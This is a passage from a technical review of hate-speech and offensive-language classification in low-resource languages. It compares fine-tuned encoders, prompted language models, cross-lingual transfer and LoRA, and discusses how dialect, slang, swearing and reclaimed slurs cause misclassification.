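The first approach is to pretrain an encoder on raw text in the target language alone, then fine-tune it on labelled posts. The encoder's entire vocabulary of word pieces can then come from that language, whereas XLM-R's vocabulary covers 100 languages, so XLM-R may split a Tigrinya word into many short fragments.

The Tigrinya experiments by Gaim and colleagues allow a direct comparison, because every model classified the same 900 comments as abusive or not:

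| Model | Parameters | Method | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TiRoBERTa (Tigrinya only) | 125 million | Fine-tuned | 86.7 |
| AfroXLMR-76L (76 African languages) | 560 million | Fine-tuned | 85.2 |
| AfriBERTa (11 African languages) | 112 million | Fine-tuned | 83.4 |
| TiELECTRA (Tigrinya only) | 14 million | Fine-tuned | 82.3 |
| XLM-R, base version (100 languages) | 279 million | Fine-tuned | 81.1 |
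| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Not published | Prompted, a few examples | 79.3 |
| GPT-4o | Not published | Prompted, a few examples | 72.1 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 4 billion | Prompted, no examples | 61.1 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | 3 billion | Prompted, no examples | 36.9 |

With 900 test comments, the margin of error on the top score is about two points either way. TiRoBERTa's lead over AfroXLMR-76L could be due to chance, but its lead over Claude is too large for that. Even TiELECTRA, which is small enough to run on an ordinary laptop, scored higher than both commercial models.

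Gaim's team also trained each model on abusiveness, sentiment and topic together, to get more training signal from the same comments. This raised TiELECTRA's abusiveness score by 1.9 points but lowered TiRoBERTa's by 0.6 and XLM-R's by 1.2.

Context about the video hurt the fine-tuned models but helped the prompted ones. Adding the video's title made all five fine-tuned models slightly or much worse at detecting abuse, and XLM-R lost six points. With the title and a description of the video, GPT-4o without examples rose from 71.1 to 74.7 and Claude from 59.2 to 72.0. This may be because fine-tuned models learn accidental links between titles and labels, while prompted models have no training labels to link titles to.

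### One model for several languages

In the second approach, researchers pool labelled posts from several languages that share a labelling scheme, fine-tune one multilingual encoder on them, and test it on each language separately. A good multilingual encoder gives similar vectors to posts with similar meanings in different languages, so training on insults in isiZulu can help the model recognise insults in isiXhosa.

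In *AfriHate*, pooling the training data for all 15 languages raised AfroXLMR-76L's average macro-F1 from about 76 to about 78. The score rose in 12 languages and fell by less than a point in Hausa, Kinyarwanda and Swahili. Algerian Arabic gained 9.8 points, but the other 14 languages gained only 1.0 on average. Pooling is a modest improvement for most languages, but it requires no extra annotation once the datasets exist, and a team has only one model to maintain.

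The choice of encoder can matter more. AfriBERTa scored 30.5 on Algerian Arabic because its pretraining data contained no Arabic script, while the original AfroXLMR reached 61.2. AfroXLMR had not been pretrained on Tigrinya or Twi either, yet it came within two points of AfroXLMR-76L on Tigrinya and slightly beat it on Twi. Pretraining data that lacks the script evidently hurts an encoder much more than data that lacks only the language.

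### Labels from another language

Transfer learning uses labels from one language to train a classifier for another:

1. Fine-tune a multilingual encoder on labelled posts in a source language, such as English.
2. Keep the resulting weights. If the target dataset has the same classes, keep the classification layer too; if not, replace it with a new one.
3. Continue fine-tuning on labelled posts in the target language. Leaving out this step is called zero-shot transfer.

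In *Multilingual Offensive Language Identification for Low-resource Languages*, Ranasinghe and Zampieri (2020) trained XLM-R on the 14,100 English tweets of OLID, then transferred it to other languages. Transfer raised macro-F1 from 0.80 to 0.86 in Hindi, from 0.81 to 0.84 in Bengali and from 0.72 to 0.75 in Spanish. Most of the Hindi gain was in the offensive class, where F1 rose from 0.71 to 0.85. For Bengali, they had to replace the classification layer because the data has three classes of aggression instead of OLID's two labels, so only the encoder's general ability to represent hostile text carried over.

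Gaikwad and colleagues then tested whether a related language is a better source than English:

| Source of the first labels | Source posts | Score without Marathi labels | Score after training on 1,874 Marathi tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.91 |
| Hindi | 8,000 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Bengali | 4,000 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| English, labelled by models (SOLID) | 120,758 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| English, labelled by people (OLID) | 14,100 | 0.79 | 0.93 |

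Without any Marathi labels, the Hindi-trained model did as well as the LSTM trained on Marathi. The choice of source data mattered most before training on Marathi. After that training, the gap between the Hindi and OLID models shrank to one point, or about six of the 625 test tweets, which is too few to rank them.

Hindi also has the advantage of sharing a script with Marathi. Bengali uses a different script, and its posts came from a different platform, but 4,000 Bengali posts were still slightly more useful than 120,758 English tweets. This suggests that related vocabulary or a shared culture of insults also helps, although comparing three source languages cannot separate the two effects.

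Transfer can also fail completely. In *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data*, Dang, Mitrović and Granitzer fine-tuned a BERT encoder on 72,791 English posts and tested it on other languages. Its macro-F1 was 45.2 on a Vietnamese dataset and 36.2 on a Spanish one. Labelling every post neutral would score about 45.1 and 36.3, so the English training was essentially no help in either language. This is probably because the encoder's representations of the languages had much less in common than XLM-R's do. A team can easily detect this failure by comparing the transferred model's score with the score from giving every post the same label.

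Differences between definitions can lower a classifier's scores even within one language. Dang's team reduced 16 datasets to two labels, "hate" and "neutral", and counted offensive posts as hate where a dataset distinguished the two. One of these datasets is AHSD, a collection of English tweets of which 83% are hateful or offensive. BERT scored 91.4 on AHSD when its training data included posts from that collection, but only 49.4 when it was trained on seven other datasets. Qwen2.5-14B, a language model with 14 billion parameters, scored 84.9 on AHSD before any fine-tuning and 74.9 after fine-tuning on the same seven datasets, because it had learned their definitions of hate.

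Zero-shot transfer carries the greatest risk of a mismatch in definitions, because there are no target labels to correct the source definition. A model trained on OLID would learn to flag "Damn, what a beautiful goal that was!", even if the target scheme treats such swearing as harmless. A mismatch may also explain why Spanish gained less than Hindi from OLID. The Spanish data comes from HatEval, whose hate class is much narrower than OLID's offensive class, whereas the Hindi labels combine hate with other offence.

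### Prompting a large language model

A classification prompt usually contains the class definitions, any labelled examples, the new post and an instruction to return exactly one label. A program then extracts the label from the reply, or marks the reply invalid if it contains none. Because prompting does not change the model, every request must repeat the definitions and examples.

*AfriHate* compares SetFit, a method designed for very small datasets, with ten prompted models, whose scores are averaged over five wordings of the prompt. SetFit trains a sentence encoder to give examples similar vectors only if they belong to the same class, then trains a simple classifier on those vectors. The table gives average scores for the 15 languages by number of examples.

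| Model | None | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.7 | 68.7 | 70.5 | 71.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37.0 | 57.4 | 58.0 | 58.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 37.2 | 55.4 | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| SetFit | 37.4 | 43.2 | 46.2 | 53.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 13.1 | 39.4 | 40.5 | 42.1 |

The text of the paper gives slightly lower averages for GPT-4o, 61.9 and 70.8. On either set of figures, GPT-4o was about seven points behind the multilingual fine-tuned model even with 20 examples. The first five examples helped every language model far more than the next 15, probably because a few examples are enough to show which labels to use and how strict the annotators were. SetFit was ahead of Mistral 7B throughout but still far behind GPT-4o. It kept improving, so with more labelled examples it might also overtake Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B.

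These overall scores seem to give common classes more weight. Plain macro-F1, calculated from the published scores for each class, averages 74.3 for the multilingual model and 68.0 for GPT-4o. This gap is about the same size as the gap in the overall scores, though the class scores come from one training run and one prompt. GPT-4o was ahead in Yorùbá, Algerian Arabic and Somali, mainly because it was better at recognising the rarer hate class.

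A prompted model's performance varies widely by language. GPT-4o's F1 for hate was 82.0 in Kinyarwanda, better than the fine-tuned model's 78.9, but only 64.4 in Tigrinya and 40.8 in Hausa, where the fine-tuned model reached 85.0 and 72.8. A weaker ability to process Tigrinya, or its script, is a more likely explanation for the low Tigrinya score than the fact that most of the prompts do not name politics as a target of hate. GPT-4o received the same prompt for Kinyarwanda, and politics is an even more common target in the Kinyarwanda data.

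Fine-tuned models score higher than prompted ones partly because they learn the annotators' habits in borderline cases, which is separate from how well they handle the language. They train on thousands of decisions by the same annotators who labelled the test set, while a prompted model gets a definition and at most 20 labelled examples. Some of the prompted model's counted errors are therefore cases where it applied the definition reasonably but differently from the annotators.

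Small open models have more basic problems. LLaMA-3.2 3B labelled 96.9% of the Tigrinya comments abusive when given no examples, and gave invalid replies to more than 61% of them when given some. Gemma-3 4B also got worse with examples, its score falling from 61.1 to 49.3. A team that needs to keep posts on its own computers cannot assume that a small model will follow a prompt in the team's language, even if it follows one in English.

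### Translating first

Another option is to translate each post into English and classify the translation. *Unseen Harm* (Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift, 2026) cites one study in which this worked better than prompting in three South Asian languages, and another in which it worked worse for posts that mix languages.

To measure how often translation changes the label, one experiment had five models sort about 4,500 posts from Urdu datasets into hate, offensive and normal, first in the original and then in an English translation by the same model. Gemini 2.5 Flash changed 15.9% of its labels, Claude Sonnet 4.5 16.3%, GPT-4o 18.0%, Llama 3.1 8B 27.3% and Qwen 2.5 7B 31.6%. The share of all posts whose labels changed from normal in the original to hate or offensive in English ranged from 2.4% (GPT-4o) to 9.9% (Qwen). Most of GPT-4o's changes were therefore of other kinds, such as a switch between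 hate and offensive.

The experiment measures consistency, so it does not establish which of the two labels was right. Translation quality also matters. On 125 posts, the three commercial models changed 12–15% of their labels with Google Translate and 19–25% with NLLB-200, an open translation model. All five models also classed as normal 1,216 posts that the original annotators had labelled hate. Kara-Isitt and colleagues have not reviewed these posts, and some of the labels may be wrong, but a team using any of these models on Urdu should read a sample of the posts first.

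### Fine-tuning a large model cheaply

Researchers can also combine the two main approaches and fine-tune a large language model on labelled posts. Adjusting all its weights requires a lot of memory, so they usually adjust a small addition to them. The most common method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged and learns two narrow matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

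W′ = W + (α/r) × BA

Here r is the number of columns in B and rows in A, and α controls the size of the change. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. With r = 16, B and A together contain 131,072, or 0.8% as many.

Zubair, Saeed and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Adaptation of LLMs for Hate Speech Detection in Low-Resource Languages*, used LoRA on the collection of 72,771 Roman Urdu comments mentioned earlier, 18% of which are toxic. They trained about seven million weights on 60% of the comments:

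| Model | Macro-F1 before training | Macro-F1 after LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 0.21 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.21 | 0.91 |
| Multilingual BERT | 0.15 | 0.82 |

They also tested Falcon and DeepSeek models, but the paper contains contradictory scores for both after training.

The first column is weak evidence about prompting. Labelling every comment harmless would score 0.45, and labelling every comment toxic would score 0.15, the same as multilingual BERT. That model's low score is unsurprising, because an encoder without a trained classification layer has no basis for choosing a label. Three of the language models (LLaMA, Gemma and Falcon) scored below 0.45, and the paper doesn't give the prompt it used. A current model with a clearly worded prompt might do much better.

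In the second column, which is more informative, two-billion-parameter Gemma came within three points of models several times its size, so a small model may be enough. The comparison with BERT is less fair, because researchers normally adjust all the weights of an encoder that small, and stronger multilingual encoders exist. The results also don't show that LoRA needs few labels, because the models learned from about 43,700 labelled comments, several times as many as most low-resource languages have.

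### Newer models and moderation services

GPT-5.1 is the newest model with published results on this kind of task. Tonneau and colleagues gave it a definition of hate speech and asked it to classify their random tweets in eight languages. It found a large share of the hateful tweets only by flagging far more harmless ones, and like the other models, it performed worst on non-European languages. A search in late 2026 found no published tests of the GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude 5 models on offensive language in low-resource languages, and GPT-4o's scores are a poor guide to how they would perform.

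Moderation services offered as multilingual also need testing before use. Of the public classifiers that Tonneau's team compared, Perspective API was the best at ranking hateful tweets in all eight languages. But its average precision was 31% in French, 28% in Spanish, 8% in Arabic and Indonesian, and 2% in Turkish. All of these languages have far more text and software available than Tigrinya or Twi. Kara-Isitt and colleagues point out that the service does not support Urdu, which has 246 million speakers. A team considering such a service should check that it covers their language and then test it on local posts, because an average over many languages can hide a score as low as the one for Turkish.

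### More raw text

A team with few labelled posts may still have plenty of unlabelled ones. It can use them for continued pretraining, which further trains an existing encoder to predict missing words in those posts before fine-tuning. This is meant to teach the encoder slang and spellings that are rare in the books and web pages it was first trained on.

Dang and colleagues collected text from forums, comment sections and blogs without searching for hate speech. Training BERT on 650,000 German texts raised its average macro-F1 on five German test sets from 71.9 to 75.0, but the gains were only 0.3 points in English and 0.5 in Spanish. A version trained on text in four languages scored 1.5 points higher than BERT when both were trained on labels from seven datasets, and 0.6 higher with labels from all sixteen. The abstract reports an average gain of about three points, larger than most of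 these figures.

Continued pretraining seems to help more when labels are scarce, but the experiment includes no truly low-resource language. Dang's team cite a study of African languages by Belay and colleagues, in which an encoder adapted to social media text improved by 1 to 30 points across 19 languages. The method also requires enough text. Six million texts were available in English but only 500,000 in Vietnamese, and many languages would have a small fraction of that.

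### Labels from models

In semi-supervised labelling, people label a small set, and models trained on it label a much larger one. SOLID, the large English collection in the Marathi experiment, contains over nine million tweets labelled this way by four models. It lists the models' average confidence for each tweet and how much their confidence differed. Gaikwad and colleagues kept only tweets with an average confidence above 0.85, to avoid training on uncertain labels.

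Keeping only tweets that four models classified confidently produced more than eight times as much training data as OLID, but improved results by only one point without Marathi labels and 0.2 points with them. This may be partly because the models could already classify most of these tweets, so adding thousands more gave the classifier little new information. It would learn more from difficult posts, but a person still has to label those.

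Dang's team used prompted language models as the annotators instead. The choice of model had a huge effect: among the same 240,647 web texts, Gemma2-9B labelled 6.0% as hateful and Llama3.1-8B only 0.2%. The team therefore compared three ways of combining four models:

- average their probabilities;
- mark a text as hateful if at least two models do;
- train a small program, on posts labelled by people, to learn how far to trust each model.

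The third method of generating synthetic labels worked best. A one-billion-parameter model reached a macro-F1 of 54.8 when trained on human labels, about 57 with labels from either of the first two methods, and 63.1 with labels from the third. Training on human and synthetic labels together gave 65.4. But the third method needs human labels to learn from, so it cannot replace annotation entirely.

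In a separate test, the researchers added 46,000 texts labelled by Qwen2.5-14B to BERT's training data, which raised its overall score from 71.6 to 75.2. Almost all of the gain came from one test set, AHSD, where the score rose by 29 points. On the other six English sets, the average score fell from 70.0 to 69.6. The synthetic labels probably moved the classifier towards AHSD's broad definition without making it better at the task in general.

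The score fell by 3.5 points in German and 1.2 in Vietnamese. About 87% of the synthetic German texts and 92% of the Vietnamese ones were neutral, compared with 35% of the English ones, which may have made the classifier flag too few texts. An average over languages or datasets would have hidden both problems. A team using synthetic labels should check the balance of classes in its own language and keep a test set labelled only by people.

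### Choosing by number of labels

The next table shows which approaches suit different numbers of labelled training posts. The boundaries are rough judgements based on these experiments, because none of the experiments varied the number of labels over the whole range. Every approach also needs a test set labelled by people, which is not included in these numbers.

| Training posts | What to try first | Main cost | Errors to expect |
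|---|---|---|---|
| None | A prompted current model, and an encoder trained on a related language | A fee per post for the first; half an hour to an hour of training for the second | Local insults missed; somebody else's definition applied |
| 5 to a few hundred | The same prompt with 5–20 examples | Longer requests: 20 examples mean processing 21 posts to get one label | Labels that change with the wording of the prompt |
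| About 1,000 to 5,000 | A multilingual encoder, trained first on a related language or on pooled data | About half an hour of training on one graphics card | Rare classes missed; cues specific to the dataset learned |
| 10,000 or more | An encoder pretrained on the language, or a language model with LoRA | Up to half a day of training on one graphics card | The same, and new slang missed as the data ages |

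Ranasinghe and Zampieri needed about an hour of training for English and half an hour for each other language, on a graphics card that was already old. Dang and colleagues fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model with LoRA in about 12 hours, using less than 15 GB of memory. These training costs are small compared with paying native speakers to label thousands of posts. Running costs can matter more, because a platform that uses a commercial provider pays for every post, while a small encoder can process millions of posts on the platform's own hardware.

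Providers can also withdraw commercial models. Kara-Isitt and colleagues could not repeat part of their experiment because two providers had ended access to the models. An encoder on a team's own computer keeps giving the same answers, so the team can recheck a decision with the same classifier if a user appeals.

Fine-tuned encoders and language models make different mistakes, so a team can use both. In Yorùbá, for example, it could use the encoder for abusive and neutral tweets and check possible hate with a language model, since GPT-4o was far better on that class. If their labels differ, a native speaker can decide, and that decision becomes a new training label for one of the posts that are hardest for the encoder to classify.

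## Why do classifiers misfire on dialect, slang and mixed-language writing?

A classifier can do well on a test set and still fail on posts by particular speakers. Dialect, slang and mixed-language writing cause both false positives (harmless posts flagged as offensive) and missed abuse. A classifier that has not learned what a word means to a group of speakers can label a greeting as an insult, or the reverse.

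### One word in two regions

*AfriHate* gives the example of the Hausa word *aboki*, which means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south. Suppose a training set has 100 posts containing the word, 80 of them southern insults and 20 northern greetings. A classifier that relied on the word alone would learn that such posts are offensive 80% of the time, and would flag a trader in the northern city of Kano for greeting a customer. If the proportions were reversed, it would miss the southern insults.

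The rest of the sentence can help show whether *aboki* is a greeting or an insult. A post entirely in Hausa probably comes from the north, while *aboki* in a sentence of Nigerian Pidgin is harder to interpret. But a classifier can learn this only from training posts that include both uses with correct labels, and annotators can misread the word too. Three southern annotators might all label a northern greeting as an insult, which would produce a perfect agreement score for a wrong label.

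Speakers also differ in how they hear the tone of a sentence. In *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026), Indonesian annotators from Jakarta found *dan*, the ordinary word for "and", too formal for an informal post, while those from Surabaya did not. Such differences matter because tone often determines whether a remark is a joke.

A similar confusion can arise between related languages. Polish *szukać* means "to look for", while Czech *šukat* is a vulgar verb for having sex. A multilingual classifier that learned swear words from Czech posts might flag a Polish post about looking for a lost dog, especially if users of both languages leave out the accents. It is unclear how often this happens in low-resource languages. HateCheck, an English test collection, includes harmless words that look like slurs, but Ng's team left this test out because they found no suitable words in their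 languages.

### Swearing that attacks nobody

As the English studies of swearwords showed, people often swear for emphasis or among friends. "You bastard, you actually won!" may be warm congratulations. A classifier whose training data mostly uses "bastard" in attacks will probably flag it.

The problem can get worse when a classifier applies what it learned in one language to another. The Tagalog exclamation *tangina* shortens a curse that literally calls someone's mother a whore, but a speaker can use it about a difficult exam. A classifier that has learned the literal meaning but not this usage would label the remark an attack on a woman.

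*Exposing the Limits of Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Hate Speech Detection* (Nozza, 2021) tested transfer between English, Italian and Spanish on hate against women and immigrants. Explanations of the models' decisions showed that they treated harmless, language-specific taboo exclamations as signs of hate. All three languages have plenty of text, so a lack of raw text cannot fully explain these errors. The models needed examples of how people swear in the target language.

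### Mixed languages and unfamiliar spelling

Singlish, the everyday English of Singapore, borrows from Malay, Chinese languages and Tamil. One sentence in the tests by Ng and colleagues begins "I really cannot tahan", where *tahan* is Malay for "bear" or "stand". The phrase expresses dislike, but a classifier trained only on standard English has not learned the word *tahan*.

Language-identification software may also reject mixed-language posts before anyone labels them. *AfriHate* names code-mixing and the use of two scripts as main reasons for the software's poor accuracy on African social media. A test set collected with the same software will not show that such posts are missing.

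Script can cause an even larger gap. Most of the Tigrinya YouTube comments that Gaim and colleagues collected contained Latin letters, but the Tigrinya tweets in *AfriHate* are all in Ge'ez script. Training a classifier on those tweets would give it no examples of Tigrinya insults in Latin letters. It might still recognise some from pretraining, but improvised spelling makes this less likely. Latin letters may, however, be less common in Tigrinya tweets than in YouTube comments.

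Unfamiliar spelling can cause different errors in different models. One model may miss an insult because the spelling doesn't match any insult it was trained on, while another may flag anything unusual as offensive. Researchers need to test each ability separately to find out which error a model makes and on what kind of sentence.

### Testing one ability at a time

An ordinary test set produces one score for a mixture of posts, whereas a functional test contains only sentences that require the same ability, such as recognising that a swearword is harmless. HateCheck introduced this method for English hate speech detection in 2021. Multilingual HateCheck extended it to ten languages, and SGHateCheck adapted it to Malay, Tamil, Mandarin and Singlish.

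*SEAHateCheck* adds Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, with 22 functional tests per language. Ng's team started from 655 English templates, such as "This is the first time a [group] is nominated." Language models drafted the translations, native speakers corrected or replaced them, and a program inserted the names of groups that local experts had identified. Three native speakers per language then checked a large sample. The team kept the 13,579 sentences that all three gave the intended label and none found unnatural or dependent on missing context.

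Hate speech here means abuse of a protected group, or of a person for belonging to one. Insulting someone for any other reason is therefore "non-hateful", although it would count as offensive under most of the schemes described earlier.

The next table shows the share of Tagalog sentences that three models labelled correctly. SeaLLM is a small open model for South-East Asian languages, and o3-mini is an OpenAI model from January 2025. The models were given a definition of hate speech but were not fine-tuned for the task.

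| Tagalog sentences | Correct label | SeaLLM | DeepSeek | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very negative descriptions of a group | Hateful | 100% | 54% | 98% |
| Hate expressed with swearwords | Hateful | 99% | 60% | 98% |
| Neutral mentions of a group | Not hateful | 23% | 99% | 90% |
| Positive mentions of a group | Not hateful | 25% | 97% | 91% |
| Swearing without hate | Not hateful | 75% | 100% | 100% |
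| Hate quoted in order to condemn it | Not hateful | 1% | 55% | 14% |

SeaLLM and DeepSeek both had low overall F1 scores, 57 and 66, but these scores don't show that the models made opposite kinds of errors. SeaLLM flagged most sentences that mentioned a group, even compliments. DeepSeek rarely flagged a harmless mention but missed nearly half of the crudest insults. A platform using SeaLLM would silence people for talking about minorities, while one using DeepSeek would leave many attacks on minorities online.

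All three models handled harmless swearing fairly well, but the test includes very few such sentences. Judging from the published fractions, only four Tagalog sentences of this kind passed the checks, so SeaLLM's 75% reflects one mistake.

### When fine-tuning makes swearing look hateful

Ng and colleagues also fine-tuned nine open models on 43,913 posts from existing datasets, most of them collections of hate speech. The table combines the nine models' answers on sentences that contain swearing but no hate, before and after this training. The percentages and sentence counts are calculated from each model's published scores.

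| Language | Harmless sentences with swearing | Correct before fine-tuning | Correct after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagalog | 4 | 97% | 44% |
| Vietnamese | 8 | 82% | 49% |
| Mandarin | 3 | 89% | 41% |
| Tamil | 31 | 83% | 61% |

Across the four languages, the share of correct answers fell from 85% to 56%. Only the Tamil test has enough sentences to be informative by itself, but the share fell in all four languages, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop.

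The overall scores did not show this. After fine-tuning, the F1 of SEA-LION, another regional model, rose from 58 to 74 in Tagalog. It recognised 99% of hate with swearwords, up from 55%, but its accuracy fell from 100% to 50% on harmless swearing and from 99% to 71% on neutral mentions of groups. Although Ng's team describes fine-tuning as reducing false positives overall, it increased them for this model on these sentences.

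The training labels are the most likely cause. If most training posts with a swearword are labelled hateful, the model learns to treat the word as a sign of hate. Some of the datasets also used broader definitions than the test. The Vietnamese one covers abuse aimed at any individual or group, and the Tamil one contains code-mixed comments originally labelled for sentiment, with no clear target groups. A model trained on them may have learned to detect hostility or negative sentiment rather than hate.

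This complicates the earlier finding that fine-tuned models usually beat prompted ones. Fine-tuned models learn the annotators' habits, which can include mistakes about slang, so a team needs to test the models on some separately written sentences to notice the problem.

### Quotations and unfamiliar slurs

Sentences that quote hate to condemn it caused many more false positives than harmless swearing did. The o3-mini model had the highest overall F1 of the untuned models in every language, but it labelled only 12% to 39% of these sentences correctly in Tagalog, Thai, Vietnamese, Malay, Mandarin, Singlish and Tamil. In Singlish, no untuned model exceeded 15%. Models probably misclassify such sentences because they contain the same words as the attacks they reject, as the tweet defending Russ did.

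When sentences contained local slurs, classifiers mostly erred by missing abuse. Ng's team had a language model write a further 19,802 test sentences, which were longer and more colloquial than the translated ones. On these, o3-mini recognised 97% of very negative descriptions of groups in Indonesian, 92% in Tagalog and 87% in Thai. For hate expressed with a slur, the figures were 32%, 24% and 55%. A slur can be the only hostile word in a sentence, with none of the common words, such as "stupid", that negative descriptions use.

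Some of these misses may be defensible. Native speakers checked only 100 of the machine-written sentences per language, and on average 72% of those met all the criteria. In discussing the translated sentences, the Thai annotators said some of the slurs were not rude enough to make a sentence hateful. But even in the more carefully checked Thai set, DeepSeek recognised only 15% of the slur sentences, while o3-mini recognised 82%, so at least some models do struggle with unfamiliar slurs.

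### What these tests leave out

Requiring all three annotators to agree makes the labels reliable, but it removes the sentences on which speakers from different regions disagree. A sentence with a word like *aboki* would probably fail the check if the annotators came from both parts of Nigeria. If they all came from one part, it would pass with a label that is wrong for the other. The Thai annotators and translators all spoke Bangkok Thai, so the results show little about how models handle regional varieties.

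The 12 untuned models that Ng and colleagues tested had an average F1 of 67 in Tagalog, compared with 78 in Vietnamese. Limited exposure to Tagalog seems a more plausible reason than code-switching, which the researchers suggest. Pangea, whose training covered all the tested languages except Tagalog, had the lowest Tagalog score of any untuned model and gained 14 points from fine-tuning. The study had no tests designed for code-mixing, and its translators preferred sentences in a single language, so its mostly single-language sentences cannot support the code-switching explanation.

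The tests of altered spelling cover only Singlish and Mandarin. They include missing letters, added spaces, numbers in place of letters and Chinese words in Latin letters. Several models did worse on them, and fine-tuning helped inconsistently. These alterations imitate attempts to evade a filter, but people who write Tigrinya in Latin letters are usually just writing normally, and no rule produces all the spellings they improvise.

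### Comparing dialects directly

A more direct test is to rewrite a sentence in several dialects and check whether the classifier's output changes. Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024), in *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, did this for 60 varieties in ten groups of related languages and dialects. They created the dialect versions by altering text automatically and by translating it with human help, then used three large language models to rate how toxic each version was.

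The models' judgements varied between languages and between dialects, but the models agreed with humans even less than they agreed with themselves across dialect versions. A model can therefore be consistent across dialects and still be wrong in all of them. The rewritten sentences keep the original content, which makes the comparison fair, but unlike real dialect posts, they may not include slang that has no equivalent in the standard language. A change in judgement can also go in either direction, so inconsistency alone does not show that dialect speakers face more false positives.

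The best-known evidence of unequal false positives comes from English. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. The human labels in those datasets had a similar bias. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them its dialect.

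Those classifiers are now old, and later work has refined the explanation. Harris and colleagues (2022) removed swearwords from tweets in African American English, and classifiers then flagged fewer of them, though still some. Part of the apparent dialect bias therefore comes from classifiers flagging harmless swearing. The bias is just as unfair to the writers, but the result suggests that better training examples of swearing would remove some of it.

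It is reasonable to expect similar bias against regional varieties of low-resource languages, but most of the evidence is from English. The *aboki* example shows that the cause exists in Nigeria, but not how many harmless posts a classifier flags there or whether northerners or southerners are affected more.

Training on the standard variety can also help with a dialect. Ng's team had no Singlish training data, so they fine-tuned models on two English datasets. This raised the Singlish F1 of Google's Gemma from 74 to 86 and SEA-LION's from 72 to 82. But many of the Singlish test sentences are close to the English originals, so the gain may be smaller for posts full of local slang.

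### Which remedies are worth trying?

**Recruiting annotators who know the variety** is the most direct remedy for words like *aboki*, but hiring native speakers of "Hausa" is not specific enough. A team should recruit annotators from each main region, record who labelled what, and avoid settling regional differences by majority vote, because two southerners would always outvote one northerner. The *AfriHate* team asked its Hausa annotators to mark the words that made them call a tweet hateful or abusive. If a team also records each annotator's region, it can use these marks to list the words that only one region finds offensive. An annotator from the writer's region can label the post if that region is known; otherwise, noting that the word is ambiguous is more accurate than forcing a choice.

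A classifier is more likely to learn the difference between two uses of a word if the training data contains both. For *tangina*, that means exclamations about exams and traffic as well as attacks on people. Native speakers can write such pairs with little effort, and the fine-tuning results suggest they are needed. For the same reason, Ng's team recommends adding examples of people condemning hate, but did not test whether this works. The team must keep these examples separate from the functional tests, or the classifier will only learn the test sentences.

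Spelling normalisation converts variants of a word to one spelling, or Latin letters to the usual script. This gives the classifier more examples of each word, but it can also introduce errors. For example, Tigrinya has two t-sounds with separate letters in Ge'ez, and people often write both as "t" in Latin letters, so a converter can pick the wrong letter and produce a different word. Normalising dialect spellings to the standard language may also delete the only clue to where a writer comes from. A safer method is to keep the original post, train on both versions, and check whether the converted text improves the score.

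More context can clarify what a word means. For example, a video's title may show that "bomb" refers to a film and not a threat. But in Gaim and colleagues' Tigrinya experiments, adding a video's title and description to a prompt with a few labelled examples raised GPT-4o's score by 2.5 points and lowered Claude's by 1.1. Information about a video also doesn't show the writer's dialect or friendships. Earlier messages in a conversation would be more useful for recognising a joke between friends, but datasets often omit them.

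**Error rates for each variety.** This does not correct any errors, but it shows which of the other remedies a team needs. It requires the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless posts that the classifier flags, and the miss rate, which is 1 minus recall. Here is an invented test set with a majority variety and a regional one:

| Variety | Harmless posts | Wrongly flagged | False positive rate | Offensive posts | Missed | Miss rate |
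|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 900 | 45 | 5% | 180 | 36 | 20% |
| Regional | 100 | 30 | 30% | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 75 | 7.5% | 200 | 46 | 23% |

The overall rates look acceptable because most posts are in the majority variety. Speakers of the regional variety are six times as likely to have a harmless post flagged, and the classifier misses half the abuse in their variety. Moving the threshold would reduce one kind of error but increase the other, so reducing both requires a classifier that is more accurate on the regional variety.

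Twenty offensive posts are too few to estimate a miss rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval around a miss rate of 50% runs from about 30% to 70%. A team that can pay for a few hundred more labels would therefore learn more by labelling posts in the smaller variety than by enlarging the test set in its existing proportions.

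## Can classifiers recognise reclaimed slurs?

Classifiers recognise some reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use for themselves without contempt. In the largest multilingual test so far, the best classifier found 110 of 139 reclaimed posts in Italian, where unusual spellings made many easy to spot, but only 22 of 59 in English. Almost nobody has measured this in low-resource languages.

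### The same word without the contempt

Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues (2026), in *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026*, describe reclamation as a way for members of a group to express belonging and solidarity with words that others have used against them. They draw on philosophers of language, including Bianchi, Cepollaro and López de Sa. On Bianchi's "echoic" account, the speaker repeats a hostile use of a word while showing that they reject its contempt, much as an ironic speaker repeats an opinion to mock it.

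Jeshion treats a reclaimed slur as a word that has gained new meanings. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) adopt this view and distinguish "pride" reclamation, which expresses dignity in belonging to the group, from "insular" reclamation, which expresses camaraderie within it.

The two accounts of reclamation imply different tasks for a classifier. If a reclaimed slur has a new meaning, a classifier can learn to recognise that meaning from the surrounding words, as with any ambiguous word. If the speaker is echoing an insult, the classifier has to detect an attitude that the speaker may not put into words.

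The four-class scheme doesn't clearly cover either use. A reclaimed slur is not an insult or abuse, because the writer isn't degrading anyone. It would be profanity if annotators count the slur as a swearword, and "other" if they don't.

### Why the text is often not enough

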